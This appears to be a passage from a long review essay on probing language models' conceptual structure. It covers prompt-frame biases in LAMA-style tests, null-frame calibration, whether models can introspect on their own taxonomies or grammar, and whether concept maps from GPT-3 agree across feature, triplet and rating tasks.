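Citing Webster's can't explain why the definition changes from a person to a hole, because one of the frames that cite it still produces the definition about the clergy. Replacing "the dictionary" with "my dictionary" was enough to change the definition. "A" and "to" were probably almost equally likely as the first token, so a trivial change in wording could change which one the model produced. That token determines whether the model has to define a noun or a verb.

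GPT-J showed the same sensitivity. When Watkins changed the prompt's frame to "According to the dictionary, '...' means", about 90% of the definitions closest to the centroid became "'to be' or 'to become'". This makes it hard to treat group membership as the centre of GPT-J's ontology. Watkins found that the themes overlapped heavily at greater distances, whichever frame he used, but all of his frames asked for a definition. One reader wondered whether the dictionary wording made the concepts so basic, and suggested putting the random points into a story instead.

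### Where the definitions come from

Dictionary style may explain most of this. Many dictionary entries begin "a person who", and many others describe a small piece of wood, metal or cloth. Watkins compared GPT-4's output to the guesses of someone defining a word without seeing or hearing it. A sensible guesser would start with the kinds of things dictionaries define most often.

The mention of Mormons seems too specific for that. One commenter attributed it to temperature 0, at which the model picks the most likely next word at every step and can produce a phrase that is uncommon as a whole. "A person who is not a member of the" is vague enough to fit many entries. "Church" is then a likely next word, and few names can follow "member of the Church of". GPT-4's behaviour fits this explanation. When Watkins supplied the definition as far as "Church" and allowed some randomness, over 30% of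 the completions named the Latter-day Saints and almost all the others named the Church of England.

Watkins doubted that training data could explain the themes. Communist parties appeared in the models' output far more often than Democrats or Republicans, and Anglicans far more often than Catholics, though English text surely has plenty about American elections and the Catholic Church. However, a model's prediction depends on how often a name follows "member of the", which may have little to do with how often people write about the subject. The commenter noted that "member of the Communist Party" was a stock phrase of the McCarthy era. Another reader tried the empty string on cosmo-1b, a small model trained mostly on synthetic text, and got "the set of all functions from X to Y". That is only one completion, but it suggests that the default depends on the training text.

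Other readers suspected layer normalisation, a step that repeatedly rescales the numbers at each position in the text to a standard size. If an embedding is hundreds of times longer than usual, rescaling shrinks whatever the model has added to it from the rest of the sentence, possibly including the information that this is the word to define. Watkins replied that the prompt with an empty string contains only eight ordinary tokens and still produces the same definitions. This shows that layer normalisation isn't necessary for the effect, but it could still explain why extreme embeddings produce it, because they may leave the model with no usable word, as an empty slot does.

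A commenter offered another explanation for definitions such as "a person who is not a person", which several models produced. It involves attention, the operation that brings information from earlier tokens to the position where the model is predicting the next one. On this account, the model starts with a common pattern, "a ... who is not ...", and then attends to the defined word for something to complete it. That word provides nothing useful, so the model falls back on simpler behavior, such as repeating a recent word. One of the commenter's testable predictions is that blocking attention to the first "person" should make the model end the definition sensibly, for instance with "a librarian".

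These explanations are compatible, and none of them requires the model to have an ontology. In each, the definition comes from the frame because the slot is empty. But that default may have little influence when the slot holds a real word, as in the "broccoli" example. Measuring its influence requires a large set of ordinary questions.

### Answers with the subject hidden

LAMA, the usual test set for this purpose, tests facts with frames such as "Steve Jobs was born in ...". *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) concluded from such tests that the larger version of BERT held relational knowledge comparable to that of a database extracted automatically from text.

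Boxi Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) disputed this in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (This is not the Cao whose study compared people with models on six relations.) They hid the subject as well as the answer, leaving BERT with only "... was born in ...", and recorded its probabilities for the second gap. They then compared these with the answers BERT gave when the subjects were included. The correlation was above 0.6 in more than half of the 41 relations.

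A second set of questions, WIKI-UNI, covers the same relations as LAMA but makes every answer equally common, whereas a few answers in LAMA are correct very often. The distribution of BERT's answers was nearly the same on both sets.

| | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions whose right answer is the commonest one | 22.0% | 1.7% |
| Questions whose right answer is among the five commonest | 48.0% | 7.8% |
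| Questions to which BERT gave one of its own five commonest answers | 57.9% | 52.2% |
| Questions BERT answered correctly | 30.4% | 16.5% |

The first and last rows give a rough idea of how much the subject contributes. Someone who always gave the most common answer for each relation would score 22% on LAMA without reading the subjects, and BERT scored only 8 points more. On WIKI-UNI the same strategy would score under 2%, while BERT scored over 16%. So BERT did use the subjects, though they mattered much less than its LAMA score had suggested. The paper calls this "guided guessing": the frame supplies a set of likely answers, and the subject moderately influences the choice among them.

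This also casts doubt on the search for better frames. For the relation between a thing and its kind, "x is a y" scored 30.2% on LAMA, while "x is a small y" scored 52.6%, even though size has nothing to do with the relation. For the place where somebody worked, "x was born in y" scored 40.3%, while "x used to work in y" scored 11.0%. In each case, the higher-scoring frame's answers with the subject hidden were closer to the mix of right answers in LAMA. A hypernym frame could likewise rank highly because it happens to favour the categories that the researchers chose.

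A subject's name can also hint at the answer. *E-BERT* (2020), by Poerner and colleagues, attributes part of BERT's success to names that make the answer easy to guess, according to *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022). In that case BERT would be using the subject's name without having stored the fact.

### Why better frames favour some models

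If a teacher tests two pupils' geography with sentences from a textbook that only one has read, that pupil may do better because the sentences are familiar. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?* that frames give some models this kind of advantage. They show the problem in a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

A researcher wants to know how the choice of model, M, affects the score, E. The model depends on its training text, C. Both the training text and the researcher's frame, P, depend on how people ordinarily put things into words, L. The graph therefore contains this route:

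M ← C ← L → P → E

A model may score well because the frame resembles its training text. A common source, L, then connects the model to the score through what statisticians call a backdoor path. (The full graph also includes a step in which the model and the frame together form a predictor.)

The paper finds two biases that arise from language. Prompt preference is the advantage a model gets from a frame whose wording suits it. In the most extreme case, changing only the frame raised the score of BART, a model from Facebook, from 0.2% to 71.9% on prompts about the languages people speak. Instance verbalization is the same problem, caused by the name put in the frame's slot. BERT gave Washington as the capital of "the U.S." but Chicago as the capital of "America". When tested with up to five names for each subject, each of the four models kept the same answer for fewer than 40% of subjects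 on average.

A third bias comes from overlap between the training text and the test, not from wording. LAMA draws on Wikipedia, which was in BERT's training data but not GPT-2's. After both models were trained further on the same passages from LAMA's sources, a medium-sized GPT-2 trailed the larger BERT by 9 points instead of 16.

To remove the biases, the authors average over many frames and names:

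P(E | do(M = m), r) = Σₚ Σₓ P(p, x) × P(E | m, r, p, x)

Here r is the relation, p a frame and x a way of naming the things in the question. The expression do(M = m) means that the researchers set the model to m, so the result reflects the model's own effect. In principle the sum covers every valid frame and name, but the researchers drew a sample and treated all frames and names as equally likely.

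They tested the adjustment by ranking eight models on 1,000 random selections of 20 relations. With LAMA's own frames and names, the most common ranking of all eight models came up in 25.5% of the runs. When they picked a frame and names at random each time, the figure fell to 5.5%, and with the adjustment it rose to 68.5%.

The rankings became far more stable, but this doesn't prove that they became correct. Averages vary less than single draws, so some of the added stability would have come from averaging alone. Treating all frames as equally likely is also a choice, and a different weighting could produce a different stable ranking. Averaging also can't remove a preference that all the frames share. Averaging over a dozen dictionary frames, for example, would still leave Watkins with a great many people and their groups.

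### Subtracting the null frame

Averaging helps to compare models, but to find out whether a model links "robin" to "bird" or to "animal", it is more useful to measure the frame's effect on each answer and subtract it.

Let B(a) be the probability of answer a with the null frame. Suppose that the item in the slot multiplies this by some factor G, which is large for answers that suit the item:

P(a | frame, item) = B(a) × G(a, item) / Z(item)

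Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

log G(a, item) = log P(a | frame, item) − log P(a | null frame) + log Z(item)

The last term is the same for every answer, so it can't affect their order. To rank answers by how well they suit the item, it is enough to compute

S(a) = log P(a | frame, item) − log P(a | null frame)

The following numbers are invented. The frame is "A robin is a kind of ...", and the logarithms are natural.

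| Answer | Probability with "robin" | Probability with the null frame | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| bird | 0.10 | 0.005 | 3.00 |

When the item is "robin", "animal" is a more likely completion than "bird", but the frame makes "animal" fairly likely whatever the item is. "Robin" only doubles the probability of "animal", while it makes "bird" twenty times as likely. "Bird" therefore ranks above "animal" when completions are ranked by how much the item raises their probability.

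In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) introduced a correction of this kind for GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model. They showed it one negative and one positive film review, then asked it to classify "N/A" as a review. A neutral model would have given each label 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. They therefore divided each label's probability by its probability for inputs without content, which ranks the labels in the same order as S. For LAMA they used null frames such as "N/A was born in". The correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's score from 23.5% to 30.1% when the prompt contained no solved examples. With eight solved examples, the score was about 64% with or without the correction, perhaps because the examples had already shown the model what sort of answer to give.

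Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) reached nearly the same formula in *Surface Form Competition* while working on a different problem, that different wordings of the same answer have to share the available probability. A model asked what someone should use to submerge himself in water may put most of its probability on "bathtub", which leaves little for "whirlpool bath", the only sensible option on the list. The researchers divide each option's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral text, such as "the answer is:". Their score was the best or joint best on 62% to 87% of the test sets, depending on the size of the model.

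### What the correction can't fix

The formula assumes that the frame favours the same answers whatever is in the slot. But "shrimp is a ..." produced opinions. If "is a" produces opinions mainly when it follows the name of a dish, subtracting a null frame won't remove them.

The corrected scores also depend on the choice of null item. Suppose the researcher fills the slot with a made-up word that sounds like a bird's name, and the null probabilities are 0.05 for "animal" and 0.06 for "bird". The scores are then 1.39 and 0.51, and "animal" is ahead again. Zhao and colleagues tried nine null items on two tasks. All nine improved accuracy, but by different amounts. On film reviews, accuracy rose from 66.5% to 69.1% with "the" and to 79.3% with a string of random letters. On news topics, accuracy was 57.3% with "abc" and 64.5% with "N/A". An empty string isn't neutral either, since GPT-4 treated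 it as a person in one frame and as digging a hole in another. Zhao and colleagues averaged three null items, which makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but the average may still not be neutral.

Rare answers cause another difficulty. If the invented example included "redbreast", with a probability of 0.001 after "robin" and 0.00001 with the null frame, it would score 4.61 and beat "bird", though the model would hardly ever write it. Small errors in such tiny probabilities can also change the score a great deal. Holtzman and colleagues found that estimates of an answer's probability without any context varied wildly, so they measured it after a short text from the same task instead.

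The correction can also discard useful information, because an answer that is common in general is often right. On a set of easy science questions, where many of the right answers were stock phrases, the correction lowered the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%.

Even a perfect null frame would not remove associations between words. "Shrimp" makes "side" more likely than the frame does by itself, so "side" scores high even if the link comes only from menus.

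## Can a model report its own taxonomy when asked?

Subtracting a null frame requires a model's probabilities, which many companies don't release. But anyone can ask a chat model what its categories are. When Köhler and Neuhaus asked ChatGPT 3.5, it listed categories from the philosophical literature, and it gave different answers when they changed the question slightly.

The prompt's wording probably explains part of this. People rarely write "ontological categories" outside philosophy, so a program that predicts text will continue the way philosophers do. *Ontologies in Design* (2025) similarly found that four chatbots, including GPT-4 and Microsoft's Copilot, defined "ontology" much as Western philosophers do. When asked about the ontology behind its beliefs, Copilot answered a different question, saying that it didn't "exist in any ontology".

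### Asking indirectly

Köhler and Neuhaus began by asking for comparisons of ordinary things, such as a monkey and a hammer. They used the general terms from the model's replies in new questions, such as "Are shadows inanimate objects?", and asked how the monkey differs from its behaviour. They varied the questions, kept the categories that recurred, and arranged them in a hierarchy by hand.

At the top is "entity", which divides into concrete and abstract entities. A third group, features, can be either.

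| Category | What belongs to it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete: object | natural things, living or not, and things people make for a purpose | birds, stones, tools |
| Concrete: occurrence | actions, phenomena, behaviour | a kickflip, birds flying south for the winter |
| Abstract: concept | ideas with no physical presence | time, the concept of a bird |
| Abstract: value | expressions of a quality or an amount | moral values, numbers |
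| Abstract: process | sequences of actions or changes | photosynthesis, a ride on a skateboard |
| Abstract: characteristic | traits of a whole class, or typical of an individual | the roundness of apples, somebody's dark humour |
| Feature | details of one particular thing | the roundness of my apple |

Much of this taxonomy is traditional. Philosophers have separated living from non-living things since Aristotle. Other parts are odd. For example, a kickflip counts as concrete, but the skateboard ride that contains it counts as abstract. ChatGPT linked the two by describing actions as manifestations of processes. It is hard to know how much of this comes from ChatGPT and how much from the effort to fit many conversations into one hierarchy.

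The indirect questions aren't neutral either. Asking for the difference between a monkey and a hammer calls for a contrast, and the obvious one is that only the monkey is alive. If the second item had been a banana, the reply might have contrasted animals with food. Asking about the monkey's behaviour also introduces behaviour as something to classify.

A blogger gave ChatGPT a vaguer request in October 2023: "Give me a list of 20 things, anything." It listed a beach ball, a rainbow, a bicycle and 17 other physical things. A second list also contained mostly physical things, though it included jazz music and classic literature. Love, freedom and justice appeared only when the blogger asked for purely abstract things.

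This request is rather like a null frame because it names no subject, and the answers suggest that physical objects are ChatGPT's default. But "thing" often means a physical object in English, so asking for "20 topics" might have produced a different list. The 20 items also aren't independent observations, because the model predicts each item from the ones it has already written. After a beach ball and a rainbow, a bicycle is more likely than justice. An informal study like this can suggest a hypothesis and show that a model does something at least once. To measure the preference, a researcher would need to ask for one thing at a time in hundreds of new chats, vary the noun, and give people the same request.

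### Shadows, flags and litter

The hierarchy has several problem cases. Köhler and Neuhaus asked ChatGPT in two separate chats whether a shadow is a concrete entity. It said yes in one, describing a shadow as an observable and tangible part of the physical world, but in the other it said that shadows can be observed but are not objects. It classed litter as an artefact in one chat but not in another. It called glaciers objects in one session and occurrences in another, though never both in the same session.

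In ChatGPT's definitions, physical entities have "a tangible, material existence" and abstract ones lack it, so everything should be one or the other. But in some of its answers, shadows lacked such an existence and still weren't abstract.

There are three plausible explanations for such inconsistencies, and each calls for a different check.

Contradictions between chats can be sampling noise, because ChatGPT draws its words partly at random. If it classifies a shadow as concrete with probability p, two chats will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). When p is 0.9, a fairly firm preference, they will disagree 18% of the time. A researcher who tried ten such items, twice each, would find at least one contradiction 86% of the time. To check for this, the researcher can repeat each question many times and report the proportions.

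Some of the conflicting answers may come from ambiguous words. "Entity" can mean anything that exists or just "object", and a shadow is an entity in the first sense but arguably not in the second. It is similarly unclear whether litter is an artefact, since a crisp packet is one but nobody manufactures litter. Ambiguity may also explain why ChatGPT described the national flag as having physical and abstract characteristics, and then as physical and not abstract. A flag is a piece of cloth that stands for a country, and the two answers conflict only if having an abstract characteristic makes something an abstract object. If ambiguity is the cause, defining the term in the question should make the answers agree.

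If a model's answers keep changing over many repetitions, even when the prompt defines its terms clearly, the model may have no settled way of classifying the item.

Köhler and Neuhaus consider the ambiguity of "entity" as an explanation for the two answers but reject it. They call the difference purely stochastic and compare looking for a reason behind it to pareidolia, the tendency to see faces in clouds. However, both explanations could be true, because random sampling may determine which sense of "entity" the reply uses. The reasons ChatGPT gave don't help much in explaining the difference. If a reply opens with its verdict, the model generates the reasons afterwards, to fit that verdict.

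Some of their own observations also suggest that random noise isn't the whole explanation. They warn that even with settings that make ChatGPT repeat itself exactly, a tiny rewording that keeps the meaning may still reverse an answer, which random sampling can't explain. They also noticed that ChatGPT classifies phenomena, the category above shadows, as sometimes concrete and sometimes abstract, just as it does shadows. Unrelated random errors wouldn't tend to follow the hierarchy.

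A model's answers within a session may agree because it predicts each one from text that includes the earlier ones. Such agreement is therefore weak evidence of a stable category.

### An ontology of the text

Köhler and Neuhaus hold that their hierarchy describes ChatGPT's text and not ChatGPT. They start from three ordinary senses of "ontology": a document that lists categories, a person's conception of a subject (such as Galen's of human anatomy), and the categories that exist in reality. In their view ChatGPT has none of these. It doesn't contain a copy of any such document, it has no access to reality beyond its training texts, and it lacks the understanding that a conception requires. They therefore define a fourth sense:

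- A text T is ontologically committed to Ks if and only if T logically entails that Ks exist.
- An ontology of T is a set of sentences about how these categories are related, as consistent with T as possible.

The definition has a technical problem because in standard logic a contradiction entails everything, so a text that contradicts itself about flags would be committed to unicorns too. Köhler and Neuhaus avoid this in practice by keeping only the categories that recur, but then recurrence, rather than entailment, determines which categories count.

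The choice of text T also matters. ChatGPT will write as a Platonist or an Aristotelian on request, and Köhler and Neuhaus avoided prompts that lead to philosophical positions. Their hierarchy is therefore the one found in ChatGPT's answers to everyday questions about comparison and classification.

The premises vary in strength. Lack of access to reality doesn't rule out having a conception, since Galen had one that was often wrong. ChatGPT contradicts itself, but most of its answers changed little when Köhler and Neuhaus rephrased the question. Their premise that ChatGPT can't introspect about its categories fits how it responded when they asked for a list. But an English speaker can put "big" before "red" in "a big red ball" without being able to state the rule, and a model could likewise use categories it can't report. Researchers have tested this possibility with grammar, because they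 can measure what a model has learned about grammar without asking it.

### Questions about language

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, explain the two methods with the words "The keys to the cabinet". The direct method compares two probabilities:

P(are | The keys to the cabinet) and P(is | The keys to the cabinet)

One method compares the probabilities a model gives to the grammatical and ungrammatical forms of a verb. If the grammatical form's probability is higher, the model has learned something about subject-verb agreement. The other method asks a metalinguistic question, such as "What word is most likely to come next?" A model that did this task perfectly would give the same probabilities as in the first method. But to answer correctly, it needs both the grammatical distinction and the ability to report it,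 so a wrong answer could come from lacking either.

Hu and Levy compared the methods on four tasks, with three wordings of each question.

| Task | Example | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word | "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large ..." | 384 factual sentences and 222 news items |
| Choose between two words | "The archer released the arrow" or "interview" | 395 pairs |
| Judge one sentence at a time | Is "Every child have studied" good English? | 735 pairs |
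| Compare two sentences | Which is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied"? | the same 735 pairs |

*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) explains why the sentences in each pair differ as little as possible. A sentence's probability depends on its message as well as its grammar, so a grammatical sentence with a strange message can be very improbable. When two sentences have almost the same message, the difference in their probabilities mainly reflects grammar.

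The six models were three sizes of Google's Flan-T5 and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The direct method nearly always did best. As the tasks and questions became less like ordinary word prediction, the two methods agreed less. Hu and Levy measured the probabilities of the possible answers instead of sampling one, so sampling noise can't explain the gap. They concluded that a wrong answer to a metalinguistic question is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the distinction.

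Hu and Levy suggest calling a model's probabilities its competence and its answers its performance. Linguists make the same distinction when a tired speaker makes a mistake in a language he knows. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued against applying it to language models, on the grounds that a person can correct a slip when given more time, but extra time doesn't help a model. Hu and Levy point out that models do correct some errors when they see worked examples or write out their reasoning first.

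One exception was a preliminary test in Mandarin, where GPT-3.5 got about 60% of sentence comparisons right by the direct method and 80% when asked. Hu and Levy suspect that the extra Chinese text in the question helped a model built mainly for English.

### Does a correct answer come from introspection?

A model might answer a grammar question by drawing on the same knowledge that it uses to write. It might also rely on something separate, such as what grammar books say. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tried to tell these apart using 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. For 1,048 pairs of sentences, S₁ and S₂, they calculated two preferences:

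ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

ΔMeta = log P(answer that picks S₁) − log P(answer that picks S₂)

They averaged ΔMeta over both presentation orders to cancel any preference for the first option. They used eight questions, including one about which sentence "you, as a large language model" would be more likely to produce.

Most models were accurate by both methods, but the methods agreed only slightly more than their accuracy alone would produce. Song and colleagues found a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each method were right 90% of the time, the two would agree on 82% of pairs even if their errors were unrelated, and a kappa of 0.25 would raise that only to 86.5%. On the 294 pairs where the models differed enough to be informative, the correlation between a model's ΔMeta and its own ΔDirect never exceeded 0.25.

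Even a strong correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities wouldn't prove introspection. If the answers match a similar model's probabilities equally well, they may reflect only what the two models share. Song and colleagues therefore tested whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than those of a similar model. The most similar models were versions of OLMo, an open model, that differed only in the random seed used in training. On the informative pairs, the average correlation was 0.134 when the answers and probabilities came from the same OLMo model and 0.145 when they came from different ones. Introspection should make the first figure higher, but it was slightly lower, and the difference was not statistically significant.

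They repeated the test with word prediction on four sets of 1,000 items. Two sets were meaningless text with no correct answer, so that models couldn't agree simply by both being right. Again they found no advantage for a model's own probabilities.

They acknowledge that failing to find introspection doesn't prove it is absent, and that larger closed models might have it. Their best-controlled comparisons were between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) mentions model size as a limit on the result, though the largest model in the study had 405 billion parameters.

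*Looking Inward* (2024) provides more favourable evidence. It reports that models trained to predict their own outputs did so better than other models trained on the same outputs. Song and colleagues object that the study didn't control for how similar the models were to begin with. The study's models also failed to predict some properties of their longer responses. This is discouraging for taxonomies, because a model's taxonomy summarises its answers across a huge number of conversations.

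*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) gives a stricter definition of introspection, which requires a model to learn about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. ChatGPT's list of categories doesn't meet this standard, since an outsider could have copied it from a philosophy textbook.

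### When asking works better

Larger models are better at answering questions about language. In the 2025 study of 21 models, those with at least 70 billion parameters were more accurate when asked than when tested by the direct method, while smaller ones showed the reverse.

In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) found larger gaps in seventeen newer models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. Pasternak tested them on which word in a sentence should be stressed. For example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?", but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is a strange one. Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs and marked the stress in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics. Every model did better than chance by the direct method. Small models did worse when asked, but the largest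 Gemma 4 model chose the right sentence 95.3% of the time with the better of two prompts, far above its direct score.

Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely write a stressed word unprompted, so both sentences are improbable and comparing them is less reliable. In a question, the stress is already in the text the model reads. If this is right, stranger markings should hurt the direct method more. When Pasternak replaced the capitals and italics with random symbols, as in "$:#book#:$", the number of cases where asking for a choice significantly beat the direct method rose from five to twelve.

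This matters for taxonomies because hardly anyone writes "A shadow is a concrete entity". A model's probabilities may therefore be a poor guide to such general categories, and asking a capable model may work better. Pasternak also suggests that probabilities test something like production, while questions test something like comprehension. If so, a model could have two systems of categories that only partly overlap, and neither would be the real one.

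### Stating a rule and applying it

A model may also state a rule correctly and then fail to apply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. For the concepts they had defined correctly, the models misjudged whether something was an example about 27% of the time, while guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. They failed 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example.

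Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a person who can define a concept wouldn't fail like this. They support this with examples of the models' mistakes, but they didn't give people the same tests. Their claim seems doubtful for some of the material. The psychology items included posts from a Reddit forum, and people who can define the sunk cost fallacy may well disagree about whether a post contains it.

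Another of their tests avoids this problem because it needs no answer key. The researchers had a model write an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the text was an example. On average, models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. The rate ranged from under 2% for o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering, to 32% for GPT-4o.

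*PotARCin* (2026) describes a stricter check on five models. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the model must infer the rule and write it as a computer program. The researchers can run the program, so applying the rule doesn't depend on how someone interprets an ambiguous word such as "entity". Even when the program was correct, models frequently contradicted it in other tasks, such as judging whether a new pair of grids followed the rule. When the model's answer in the other task was also correct, it agreed with the program 99.1% of the time on one set of puzzles and 94.0% on another. The contradictions therefore seem to come mainly from misapplying the rule.

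### What a bad answer permits one to infer

If a model states a taxonomy that doesn't fit its other answers, we can infer that its report is unreliable, but not that the model sorts things at random. The models Hu and Levy tested had learned grammatical distinctions that their answers often failed to show, and the same could be true of the distinction between objects and events.

An unstable answer is even weaker evidence about a model's categories until somebody has repeated the question and defined its terms. If the answer still changes, that is evidence that the model lacks a stable concept of the item in question, such as a shadow, but not that all its categories are unstable. ChatGPT has trouble with shadows but may still distinguish firmly between monkeys and hammers.

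A sensible, stable answer also doesn't show that the model uses the categories it lists, because the model could have learned the list from a book. To check, a researcher could adapt the near-twin comparison by asking two similar models for their taxonomies, having both sort several hundred things, and seeing which taxonomy better predicts each model's sorting. If the second model's taxonomy predicts the first model's sorting as well as the first model's own does, there is no reason to think the first model was reporting on itself.

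## Do different tasks reveal the same concepts in one model?

A researcher who doesn't trust a model's description of its own categories can try to infer them from its other answers. Psychologists do this with people. They ask one group to list the features of things such as hammers and snakes, ask another group to judge which things are alike, and then check whether both tasks produce the same groupings.

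Different tasks should give similar results, apart from measurement noise, if the model uses one conceptual structure to answer them all. There is little reason to expect this similarity if the answers come from each task's wording and the wording differs. Agreement between tasks is therefore better evidence that the model has a category than agreement between paraphrases of one question.

Disagreement between tasks is harder to interpret. There may be no common structure, one task may measure the structure badly, or the tasks may measure different things. For example, a person can consistently say that a watermelon is like a grape because both are fruit, and like a beach ball because of its size.

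### Thirty words and three tasks

Suresh, Padua and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral estimates of conceptual structure are robust across tasks in humans*, compared the concepts revealed by different tasks, using the names of 15 tools and 15 reptiles (the reptiles include a toad and a salamander). They tested people, GPT-3 and two FLAN models, which Google had trained to follow instructions.

| Task | People | Models |
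|---|---|---|
| Features | About 1,000 Belgians listed features in Dutch, and four raters judged which features fitted which words | Listed the properties of each thing, then answered a yes-or-no question about every pairing of word and feature |
| Triplets | 18 online workers in the United States each chose 200 times which of two words was more similar to a third | Made the same kind of choice in one word |
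| Ratings | Ten people rated how similar two things were, from 1 to 7 | Gave a single number from 1 to 7 |

The researchers turned each set of answers into distances between words. For features they used the cosine distance. If word a has nₐ features, word b has n_b, and they share s, the distance is

d(a, b) = 1 − s / √(nₐ × n_b)

If a hammer and an axe had 20 features each and shared 15, the distance between them would be 0.25. Similarity ratings are simpler, since a high rating means a short distance.

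Triplets give only choices, so a program has to find distances that would explain them. It places the words in a space of three dimensions and moves them until the distances predict the choices as well as possible. In a typical version,

P(j is chosen over k as more similar to i) = f(Dᵢₖ − Dᵢⱼ)

where D is the squared distance between two words, and f rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ when the two options are equally far away.

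Each task thus produces a map of the 30 words. Two maps can show the same layout even if one is upside down or drawn to a different scale, so the researchers compare them by a Procrustes alignment, which shifts, rotates and rescales one map to fit the other as closely as possible. The squared Procrustes correlation measures how well they then match:

R² = 1 − (squared distances left between matching points) / (total squared spread of the points)

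It is 1 when the maps match perfectly. Like ordinary r², it can be read as the share of variation in one map that the other captures.

For people, agreement was 0.96 between features and triplets, 0.84 between features and ratings, and 0.72 between triplets and ratings. These figures are high, especially given that the people who listed features and those who judged triplets differed in language and country.

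GPT-3's feature and triplet maps agreed at 0.72, but the map from its ratings matched the other two much less well. FLAN-T5-XXL's ratings did not even separate living things from nonliving ones.

### The argument about a conceptual core

Suresh and colleagues concluded that a language model may have no conceptual "core". In some theories of human memory, people use the same knowledge about hammers whether they are naming, sorting or describing them, and the task has little effect on that knowledge. GPT-3, by contrast, computes its representation of a word partly from the surrounding words. They argue that it is therefore unclear whether a word has any meaning in the model apart from its context, and that a new task could reorganise its whole conceptual structure.

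That argument is incomplete, because a representation can change with its context while its relations to other representations stay the same, just as passengers sitting on a moving train all change position but stay the same distance apart. Experiments are needed to find out whether the relations change too.

The figures also support the conclusion less well than the paper suggests. Its discussion describes GPT-3's triplet map as a poor match both for people's maps and for GPT-3's own feature map. That description fits an earlier version of the study, which had only these two tasks and found that the triplet map captured less than half the variation in the feature map. In the final results, the agreement between GPT-3's two maps is 0.72, the same as between people's triplets and ratings. Nobody would conclude from that level of agreement that people have no concepts, so it is weak grounds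 for concluding that GPT-3 has none.

GPT-3 still did worse than people, who reached 0.96 on the same pair of tasks. But GPT-3's score rose from under 0.5 to 0.72 between two versions of a study on the same 30 words, so it evidently depends a good deal on the details of the procedure.

The feature task also shows this. GPT-3's lists alone, made in five runs per word, contained 580 different features but only 786 pairings of a word with a feature. A map based on them matched people's maps poorly. After GPT-3 had answered yes or no to all 17,400 possible pairings, the number marked as true rose to 7,845, and the match improved greatly. The lists had left out most of the pairings that GPT-3 accepted when asked. If the researchers had used only the lists, they might have attributed the poor match to GPT-3's concepts, when it was mostly due to missing data.

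### Unstable concepts or a badly used scale?

Much of GPT-3's incoherence comes from the ratings, possibly because the rating scale is imprecise. People's ratings also agreed less well with the other tasks, so ratings may be the least precise of the three measures. They were probably even less precise for the models, because a single answer can take only seven values, while an average over ten people can take 61. The paper reports no repeated ratings for GPT-3.

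The instructions also differed. People rated similarity on a scale from 1 to 7, while the models were also given a label for every number, including "likely dissimilar" for 3 and "likely similar" for 5. Those labels mix up how similar two things are with how likely they are to be similar. A model may also give some numbers more often whatever the question, just as a sentence frame makes some nouns more likely.

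A researcher with access to the probabilities could get a finer measure by replacing the single answer with an expected rating:

R(a, b) = Σₖ k × P(k | question about a and b), for k from 1 to 7

It would also help to convert the ratings into triplet choices. If a model rates the similarity of hammer and axe at 6 and that of hammer and cobra at 5, it has used a narrow part of the scale, but its ratings still predict the right choice, the axe. If the ratings often put the cobra closer to the hammer while the model's triplet answers favour the axe, the conflict is more serious, because a narrow range of ratings can't explain it.

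Some evidence points to a deeper problem than the scale. Suresh and colleagues had some of the models write out their reasoning before answering. This brought the maps closer to people's, but it made only some models more coherent across tasks, and none reached the human level. FLAN-T5-XXL also gave strange answers when the task used no scale, such as that a shovel is more similar to an alligator than to a spanner. The other FLAN model answered "Dangerous" when asked whether a shovel was more like a caiman or a crocodile.

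That last question has no sensible answer, and many of the triplets were like it. When a program draws three of the 30 words at random, both options come from the category opposite the first word's about 26% of the time, and all three words share a category another 22% of the time. Only 52% of triplets offer a choice between a tool and a reptile. Someone who chose the option from the first word's category when there was exactly one, and otherwise tossed a coin, could be predicted correctly about 76% of the time.

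In the earlier version of the study, a map built from some of people's triplet choices predicted 75% of the rest. People also agreed with one another 75% of the time. GPT-3's map predicted 78% of its choices. The triplets may therefore have measured little more than the division between tools and reptiles.

This makes 0.72 weaker evidence of coherence. If the division between animals and tools accounted for 85% of the spread of the points in each of two maps, and the maps agreed on nothing else, their squared correlation would still be about 0.85², or 0.72. GPT-3 could therefore have reached its figure by separating animals from tools in both tasks while arranging the animals differently in each. The cluster diagrams in the earlier version showed different arrangements within the categories. Thirty words from two very different categories are a poor test of finer distinctions, and Suresh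 and colleagues acknowledge that a larger set might give a different result.

### A stable structure inside the model

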